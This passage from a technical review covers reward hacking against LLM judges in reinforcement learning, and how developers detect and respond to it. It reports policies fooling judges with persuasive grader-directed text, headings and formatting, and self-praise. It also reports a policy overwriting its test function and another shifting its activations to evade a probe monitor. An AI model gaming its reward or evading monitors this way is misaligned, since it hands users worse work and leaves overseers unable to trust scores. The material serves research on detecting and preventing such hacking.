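A judge that scores a response immediately has to rely on an overall impression, which a confident ending can improve. If the same model can reason first, it can look up when the price rise happened, find that revenue had started falling a month earlier, and reject the explanation that the price rise caused the fall.

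Agreement with experts measures a judge's accuracy directly. A judge that agrees with the analyst on more reports makes fewer errors, though not necessarily fewer false positives. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) had several models mark medical answers against rubrics and compared their marks with the majority vote of three leading models. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 91.0 per cent of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4 per cent, but GPT-5-mini wrongly credited 7.7 per cent of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B only 5.0 per cent. Size was a poor guide across model families, since Qwen3-30B-A3B, nominally larger than GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly credited 37.1 per cent.

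### Larger judges

Size is a better guide within a family. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The judge's verdict was the whole reward. To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's threshold before training so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers. These are the results for the smaller policy, which began with an accuracy of 33 per cent:

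| Judge | Size relative to policy | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3× | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6× | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16× | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7× | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16× | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 3× | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15× | 27% | 89% | 21% |

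In every family, the policy fooled the larger judge less and kept more of its accuracy. But it fooled every judge to some degree within 150 steps of only 64 rollouts each, and judges of similar size ended up accepting 47 to 89 per cent of wrong answers. Some exploits were ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that was right until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

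Even the best judge only prevented damage. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a reward for matching the true answer raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge produced a detectable gain. (The smaller policy gained nothing detectable from the true answers either, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is not evidence against that judge.)

The judge's own quality seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. The smaller policy had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 6.3 times its size, and the larger policy had a 7-billion-parameter judge 4.9 times its size. Hacking reached the same moderate level after about 17 steps in the first pair and 45 in the second, even though the first judge had the larger size advantage over its policy. With only 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of its lead.

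### A weak and a strong judge on the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tested stronger judges on open-ended questions, which are closer to the sales reports. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with an average of about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with no programmatic checks.

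The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold reference. Before training, the judges compared with the panel's majority vote as follows:

| Domain and judge | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
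| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to about 100 per cent, so the errors are shares of all criteria, not just the unmet ones. If about 70 per cent of the medical criteria were unmet, which roughly fits the starting policy's scores, the false-positive rates were about 15 per cent for the weak judge and 7 per cent for the strong one.

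To track hacking, the researchers looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not do so 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge starts to credit criteria with a total weight of 20 across a set of sales reports between steps 100 and 125. If all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of that weight, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. The measure should err towards underestimating exploitation, because a credit counts as exploitation only when the panel rejects it unanimously.

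| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The reward rose sharply under the weak judge while the panel's score levelled off, but the two stayed close together under the strong judge. Part of the rise in the weak judge's exploitation rate may come from genuine improvements becoming rarer, which raises the rate even when the number of wrong credits stays the same. The weak judge also gave about seven times as many wrong credits in total as the strong one, although it had started with only two to four times as many false positives. The two counts use different panel rules, but the wider gap suggests that the policy learned to produce the kind of answer on which the weak judge fails.

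An outside test agreed. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to 1,000 of them:

| Step | Policy trained with weak judge | Policy trained with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policies trained with the weak and strong judges performed equally well at step 50. The weak judge's policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but the figure calculated from its scores is 19 per cent). The strong judge's policy improved until step 350 and then held nearly steady.

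The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. More capable policies thus exploited this judge about as much as a less capable one, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues.

### How the judges went wrong

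Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure. The examples here apply them to the sales reports.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 per cent).** The rubric asks for the cause of the fall and the month in which it began, and the judge accepts a report that gives only the cause.
- **Treating implicit content as explicit (34.6 per cent).** The report never mentions the missing August data, but the judge infers from a cautious tone that the author knew about it.
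- **Imprecise matching (29.4 per cent).** The rubric asks whether revenue per customer fell, and the judge accepts a sentence about total revenue.

The strong judge made fewer errors than the other, but both made these types of errors in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore help either judge by splitting compound criteria so that the cause and the month each earn separate credit.

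The panel is not clearly better than the strong judge. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the strong judge's 15 to 21 per cent may therefore be errors by the panel. Errors that the judge and panel share would not show up at all. Each configuration ran only once, so another random seed might give somewhat different curves.

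### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't supply what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the starting model. With the rubric in hand, its members preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

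| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. As a result, the policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

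The panel's instructions somewhat favored short answers in this comparison, because they included a conciseness score and a rule to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A reader who values thoroughness might prefer some of the longer answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, although models rated that too.

The strong judge still did less harm than the weak one. In a comparison across all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. HealthBench did not show the fall, probably because its rubrics also mostly reward what an answer contains. For the sales reports, a developer who uses a stronger judge should also add criteria that deduct points, such as for each causal claim that the table does not support.

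### Judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, compares judges that reason with judges that only output a score. The gold reference was GPT-OSS-120B, which Scale AI used as its strong training judge. It gave answers to general instructions an overall score from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reasoning behind each score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match the score.

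These frozen judges supplied the entire reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the judge's top score of 9, while scores from the gold reference rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold reference's scores kept rising. Agreement with the gold reference on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, did not predict which judges would have this effect:

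| Judge | Agreement with gold reference | Fall in gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold reference | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold reference | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold reference | 89.3 | No |

Longer reasoning also helped. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring reached agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge hacked it most. Those trained with the medium version did better, but on average still worse than those trained with the longest-reasoning one.

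The gold scores, which seemed to strongly favor reasoning judges, had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then shot up, so the researchers read the answers. The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it wrote text designed to persuade a grader that the answer deserved full marks. The judges' instructions already warned against such manipulation. The researchers rewrote the gold reference's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold reference still gave these answers high scores.

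The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which had not been used as a judge in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. That score placed the policy, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder technical questions, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 per cent on them.

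### Why a weaker policy can fool a stronger judge

Using a judge stronger than the policy does not limit exploitation, because the policy only has to hit on one pattern that persuades the judge in a huge number of samples.

The policy also never trained against the gold reference or GPT-4.1. Judges that learned the gold reference's reasoning may have learned its blind spots too, which would explain why outputs that fooled them also fooled the gold reference. Exploits that worked on judges that learned to reason without its help did not work on the gold reference, which fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't account for GPT-4.1, which must share some of the weaknesses for another reason. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, but that exploits learned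 against one judge also lowered the accuracy of judges outside the run.

These results are hard to reconcile with the flat exploitation rate at Scale AI, where a policy with 7 billion parameters seemed unable to get better at exploiting its judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The difference might come from the length of the runs, the training of the judges or the task.

Scale AI's medical run with this policy ended at about step 475, before the point where the Meta and Yale policies showed their sudden rise, so it may have been too short to show one. Comparing rollouts instead of steps doesn't settle whether it was. The medical run used about 1 million rollouts (five passes over 12,519 prompts, with 16 rollouts each). If the batch size of 1,024 in the Meta and Yale experiment counts prompts, the rise came after 5.7 to 8.2 million rollouts. If it counts rollouts, the rise came after 0.7 to 1 million, which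 the medical run also reached.

Training the smaller judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B may have made them easier to exploit. Scale AI's policy had to find exploits that worked on GPT-OSS-120B, while the Meta and Yale policies only needed ones that worked on a smaller imitator. The imitator may have rewarded early, crude versions of an exploit that GPT-OSS-120B would have rejected. Once refined, the exploit worked on GPT-OSS-120B too.

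The tasks also differed. When the judge gives one overall score, a single persuasive passage can earn the answer the full reward. Under a rubric, the passage has to convince the judge separately that each of about 26 specific points is present. Rubrics did not protect the 14-billion-parameter judge in the Meta and Yale experiment, but that judge still gave one overall score and did not reason.

The choice of policy may also have contributed. The Llama policy reached such high scores on Arena-Hard-V2, but the two Qwen-based policies did not, and Scale AI's policies were all Qwen models. The flat exploitation rate in Scale AI's run with the strong judge is good evidence for runs of a few hundred steps, but it will remain weak evidence for runs of thousands until someone repeats the run for several times as long.

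### A stronger judge in a hybrid reward

Neither of these experiments included programmatic checks. Yoon and colleagues, whose policies learned to satisfy formal constraints with worse answers, also tried adding a judge to that reward:

R = c + 0.1 × b

Here c is the share of constraints the answer satisfies, as checked by code. The bonus b is 1 if the answer satisfies at least one constraint and the judge rates it above that judge's average, and 0 otherwise. As in the report-writing example, the small weight makes no difference when all rollouts in a group satisfy the same share of constraints.

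The researchers compared two judges, the starting policy itself and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the final answers from 1 to 10:

| Policy | Judge | Constraint score | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Starting policy | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Starting policy | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.0 | 5.32 |

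The larger judge clearly improved the quality of the Tülu policy's answers but made the policy slightly worse at following constraints. For the Qwen policy, the difference in quality was slight. Results on nine measures from three other instruction-following benchmarks were split almost evenly, with the larger judge leading to the better result on five for Tülu and six for Qwen.

The benefit may have been modest partly because the larger model was not a much better judge. In Scale AI's comparison, that model wrongly credited 37.1 per cent of medical criteria, although marking a criterion is a different task from rating a whole answer. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the same rating instructions as the training judges, which favours any policy trained to satisfy them. The scores are from after training, so they don't show whether either judge became less reliable during the run.

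### What a strong judge costs

The judge scores every rollout, so a more expensive judge raises the cost of every step. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), one policy step took 7,716 requests to the judge on one dataset and 6,908 on another. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 7 million requests.

Reasoning multiplies the compute each request needs. In the example of 512 sales reports per step over a thousand steps, a judge that writes 982 tokens per verdict produces about 500 million tokens, compared with 22 million for one that writes 43. The Meta and Yale researchers used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Their runs of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them singly, because the number of comparisons grows with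 the square of the group size. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the tradeoff between extra accuracy and extra tokens varies by subject and benchmark, so developers should measure it on their own task.

A large judge does not always need so much compute. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters but activates only about 5 billion for each token, and it can run on a single GPU. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a run with this judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four without it, an increase of 33 per cent in time and 66 per cent in GPU-hours.

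Much of the extra time can be idle time. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate computers and measures the overhead, which is the time each training round takes beyond running the agent and its environment. Most of that overhead was spent waiting for verdicts. Judging the early parts of a rollout while the policy was still working on the rest cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round.

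Small judges trained for one task can use far less compute than a large judge. For a policy that checks factual claims, *DecomposeRL* (2026) replaced a judge of 32 billion parameters with eight judges of 400 million parameters each. This cut the run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-time 24 GPU-hours to train the judges, and average accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 85.8 per cent. The saving makes small judges attractive for short runs, but Wang's results suggest that they may fail sooner when training continues.

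A smaller judge can also be enough if the training method restrains the policy. With gradient regularization, which the section on frozen judges described, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave the same accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it. But this saved little time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 84 minutes for the regularized run and 88 for the unregularized one, with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters.

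Developers can also reserve the strong judge for difficult cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model that takes little compute to run scores most answers, and only those with uncertain scores go to the strong judge. This worked better than sending the judge the same number of answers chosen at random. But in a long run, training will push the policy toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores high with confidence, and those never reach the judge. Also sending the judge a random share of the confident cases would give it a chance to catch these errors.

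## Detecting when judge reward and accuracy diverge

Even a judge far more capable than the policy can end up rewarding bad work, and the reward rises in much the same way whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. Developers therefore need to tell the two apart during the run. The most direct way is to compare the judge's verdicts with a gold reference at regular intervals.

### A monitoring routine

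The routine has five steps:

1. Before the run, set aside tasks that the policy won't train on. Each needs either an answer that the judge can't see or an expert who will mark the policy's attempts.
2. At fixed intervals, for example every 50 steps, sample answers to these tasks from the current policy.
3. Score every answer with both the training judge and the reference.
4. Plot the two acceptance rates and the gap between them.
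5. If the gap widens past a limit chosen in advance, raise an alarm and act on it.

The gap depends on both kinds of error:

gap = judge's acceptance rate − reference's acceptance rate
= (answers wrongly accepted − answers wrongly rejected) / answers audited

With a lenient judge, the gap between judge reward and accuracy is large from the start, so the warning sign is a widening gap. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel out. If the judge makes 30 of each in 200 reports, the gap is zero, so the false-positive rate is worth plotting too.

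In the sales-report example, a run might produce these invented figures:

| Step | Programmatic check passes | Judge accepts conclusions | Analyst accepts conclusions | Gap | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 70% | 66% | 4 points | 0.76 |
| 300 | 98% | 84% | 80% | 4 points | 0.91 |
| 500 | 100% | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 0.95 |
| 700 | 100% | 96% | 70% | 26 points | 0.98 |

The programmatic check stays perfect while the conclusions get worse, because it covers only the script and the figures. The average reward rises throughout.

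The judged part therefore needs its own reference. If the analyst gave each report a single mark, half for the figures and half for the conclusions, the average would fall only from 89 to 85 per cent between steps 300 and 700, even though the share of sound conclusions fell by ten points.

### How many reports to audit, and how often

An audit is a sample, so its result varies by chance. If the true rates of sound conclusions at two checkpoints are p₁ and p₂, and the analyst reads n reports at each, the standard error of the difference is

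√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 200 reports per checkpoint and a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0008 + 0.00105), or 4.3 percentage points. The ten-point fall is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop that large in about one comparison in a hundred.

That looks comfortable, but an alarm set at two standard errors would still miss such a fall 37 per cent of the time, because the observed drop is often smaller than the true one. A reliable alarm needs more reports:

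| True change in sound conclusions | Size of the fall with 200 reports per audit | Reports per audit for a 90% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1.2 standard errors | about 1,500 |
| 80% to 70% | 2.3 standard errors | about 400 |
| 80% to 60% | 4.5 standard errors | about 110 |

The analyst in earlier examples read 50 reports every hundred steps and would be unlikely to notice a ten-point fall, which is only 1.2 standard errors at that sample size.

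Frequent audits also create false alarms. With a limit of two standard errors, each audit of a healthy run has a 2.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent audits would produce at least one in 37 per cent of healthy runs. Raising the limit to three standard errors nearly eliminates false alarms, but an audit of 200 reports would then miss a ten-point fall three times out of four. It is better to keep the lower limit and respond to the first alarm with a second audit of fresh reports.

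Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes each label more informative, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise. Suppose that on 200 tasks, 30 conclusions go from sound to unsound between two checkpoints and 10 go the other way. The net fall is again ten points, but the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 4.3, so the fall is 3.2 standard errors.

An analyst with time to read 2,000 reports over a run of 1,000 steps could read 200 every 100 steps or 50 every 25 steps. The smaller, more frequent audits are usually better. If the share of sound conclusions falls from 80 to 40 per cent, 50 reports are enough to reveal it, and the analyst can catch it up to 75 steps sooner. To look for slower declines, the analyst can pool the last four audits.

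A pilot run does not reliably show when audits should start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that hacking on coding tasks began at substantially different times in repeated runs, and that the initial rate of hacking did not determine when it began. Their simulator, which learns from a few smaller runs, predicted the median onset for new training settings with a relative error of 11.3 per cent. This prediction helps a developer choose between settings, but half of all runs start hacking before the median, so audits should begin early and continue at regular intervals.

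### Replacing the analyst with a panel

A panel of strong models can grade far more answers than an analyst can. To measure the exploitation rate described in the previous section, Mahmoud and colleagues ran their three panel models on 300 prompts every 25 steps. With one call per model for each answer, this takes 900 calls per checkpoint, or about 17,000 over a run of 475 steps. The panel's unanimous rejections agreed with the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the individual models' verdicts did.

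The panel can also become less accurate during the run, because exploits learned against one judge can fool others. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, accuracy at detecting cheating fell by 43 per cent for the judge the policy trained against, and by 30 to 34 per cent for three judges outside the run. A widening gap between judge and panel is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a steady gap is weaker evidence that there is none, so the analyst still needs to check a random sample of accepted reports.

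### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs neither a panel nor an analyst. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write with the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, they:

1. put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts;
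2. compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric in view;
3. compute the same average for the same answers without the rubric;
4. subtract the first average from the second.

Δ = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)] per token

Here π is the policy's probability. Δ is normally negative because the policy gives these answers a lower probability without the rubric. If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, Δ is −0.5, so a typical token is 61 per cent as likely without the rubric (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). At Δ = −0.2, it is 82 per cent as likely. While the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria, Δ rises towards zero. If the policy starts to learn the judge's mistakes instead, its answers without the rubric stop moving towards those it would write with it, and Δ levels off or falls.

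In the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, Δ and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked in mid-training, while the training judge's reward was still at or near its highest at the end.

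The signal also worked with larger policies. In medical runs with the weak judge, Δ peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping at the peak of the judge's reward. Both losses are small, so by this measure the exact stopping point mattered little in these runs.

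The researchers checked two other explanations for a rise in Δ. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout, which is evidence against the explanation that those answers got worse. Answer length increased most in the runs with the weak judge, where Δ stalled, so the rise is also unlikely to come from answers becoming longer and more formulaic.

The main limitation of Δ is that it depends entirely on the rubric, so it misses any fault the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, Δ kept rising towards zero even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when judging without the rubric. Each configuration also had only one training run, so it is unclear how often Δ would fail.

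### Sudden jumps and changes in style

A developer can easily track sudden jumps in the judge's score and changes in the outputs' length, headings, lists or stock phrases. Neither proves that the policy is hacking, since the score can also jump when the policy learns to write working scripts. But if the judged part of the reward jumps while the check results stay the same, that is a good reason to run the next audit early.

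Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes how such a jump led to a diagnosis. The project trained each of four models on four task mixtures, for 16 runs in all. A programmatic check determined the reward on mathematics problems. On factual questions from HotpotQA, GPT-4o compared the policy's answer with the correct one. In a single run, which trained Qwen3-4B only on the judged questions, the judge's scores rose sharply at around step 400. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

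The new questions did not protect against a misleading score, because GPT-4o graded those too. To investigate, Su first searched the answers for the correct name or phrase. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3 per cent of the policy's answers, but only 6.7 per cent contained the correct answer. Of the accepted answers, 85 per cent did not contain the correct one. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy is much lower on this sample than on the training curve.

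Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The results ranged only from 32 to 34 per cent, so the error was systematic. The answers' style suggested a cause. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of the policy's answers had headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run, and 55 per cent had an invented "Key context" section.

In the last test, other models added headings and lists to existing answers without changing their content, and GPT-4o graded them again. These are the shares of SimpleQA answers that it accepted:

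| Policy | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on 45% mathematics, 45% HotpotQA, 10% other | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Formatting alone more than tripled the acceptance rate for the first two policies. Su concludes that the third barely benefits because it already uses the style the judge prefers. The results with GPT-5 fit this explanation, but the ten-point gain with GPT-4o does not. A reformatting model might correct a wrong answer as it rewrites, so anyone repeating the test should also search the reformatted answers for the correct one.

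All eight runs that mixed judged questions with mathematics stayed normal. This is only weak evidence that programmatic rewards protect a policy, because three of the four runs on judged questions alone stayed normal too. If every run had a one-in-four chance of going wrong, all eight would still stay normal 10 per cent of the time. The mixed runs also contained less than half as many HotpotQA questions per step, so the exploit might have taken more than twice as many steps to appear.

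Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt to check whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no more hacking in many later runs. The new judge is also used for evaluation, so a subtler exploit that gradually raised its scores would look like progress. Continuing to search for the correct answers would help rule this out.

### Reading the training log

Real runs make it hard to test an alarm, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to solve this. They gave the judge a known flaw by adding a bonus to its score:

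reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B and the policy was Qwen3-4B. Using the clean judge as the reference makes the comparison easy to compute but doesn't account for that judge's own errors. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the point when the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

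Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to hacking:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking | Agent's estimate of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
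| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |

The onset reflects how quickly the policy finds a flaw, which the researchers call discoverability. They relate it to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, probably because rewards for good work were discouraging the feature. With only three points per dataset, this evidence is suggestive at best.

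Exploitability is how quickly the behaviour spreads after its discovery. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps, so an audit every 100 steps could miss almost the whole transition. The rigid format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers. When prompted directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format in only 66 per cent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 per cent. A more capable policy might produce difficult formats more reliably and so exploit them faster.

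General benchmarks were an unreliable way to detect the divergence. On VerInstruct, the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher than the other policy, 10.5 to 8.5.

The researchers then built an agent that reads the training log and looks for the onset of exploitation. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, tests it with code, and narrows down the step at which the behaviour began to increase. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the rigid format, which emerged gradually. General coding agents given the same logs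 were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed checkpoints without comparing them, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

This agent worked on finished logs, so it could compare the start of a run with answers from long after the hacking began. During a run, it would have to recognise the change from the first few examples of hacking. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The agent is currently most useful after an alarm, when a developer needs to know what the policy learned and which checkpoint is still sound.

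### What to do after an alarm

Once a second audit confirms the fall, the safest response is to stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the first sign of the exploit. Reinforcement makes a pattern more common well before an audit can detect it. If audits run every 50 steps and the alarm comes at step 500, the checkpoint from step 400 may already be too late.

Resuming training with the same judge would probably lead to the same exploit, so the developer should first repair or replace the judge and run the tests described in the section on retraining. Easier prompts can also help, as they did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems in the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on an easier set.

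If the developer can recognise the exploit automatically, a monitor can flag it in each rollout. The flagged rollouts can then be dropped, which researchers call screening, or penalized. The table returns to the four reports from the first section, with report C flagged and the penalty reducing its reward from 1 to 0:

| Report | Advantage with no response | Advantage if C is dropped | Advantage if C is penalized |
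|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound conclusions | +0.90 | +1.22 | +1.51 |
| B: unsound conclusions | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| C: unsound but persuasive | +0.90 | none | −0.90 |
| D: script crashes | −1.51 | −1.22 | −0.90 |

Dropping C stops the policy from learning from it, while the penalty trains the policy to avoid it. But the penalty does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags a sound report, because it teaches the policy to avoid good work, whereas dropping the report only loses one good example.

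In the coding environment, Qwen3-4B could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Penalties worked better than screening in early experiments with three runs per setting. Hacking spread to over 20 per cent of answers in four runs with screening and one with penalties, although screening harmed the policy's coding ability slightly less. One run with screening failed because the monitor dropped more than half of each batch, so the cheating answers it missed had a large influence on the update.

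The later study used ten runs per setting and found that whether a penalty or screening works better depends on the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, a penalty led the policy to shift its activations so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Screening prevented this shift completely, but the policy could still cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a language model that read the answers, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

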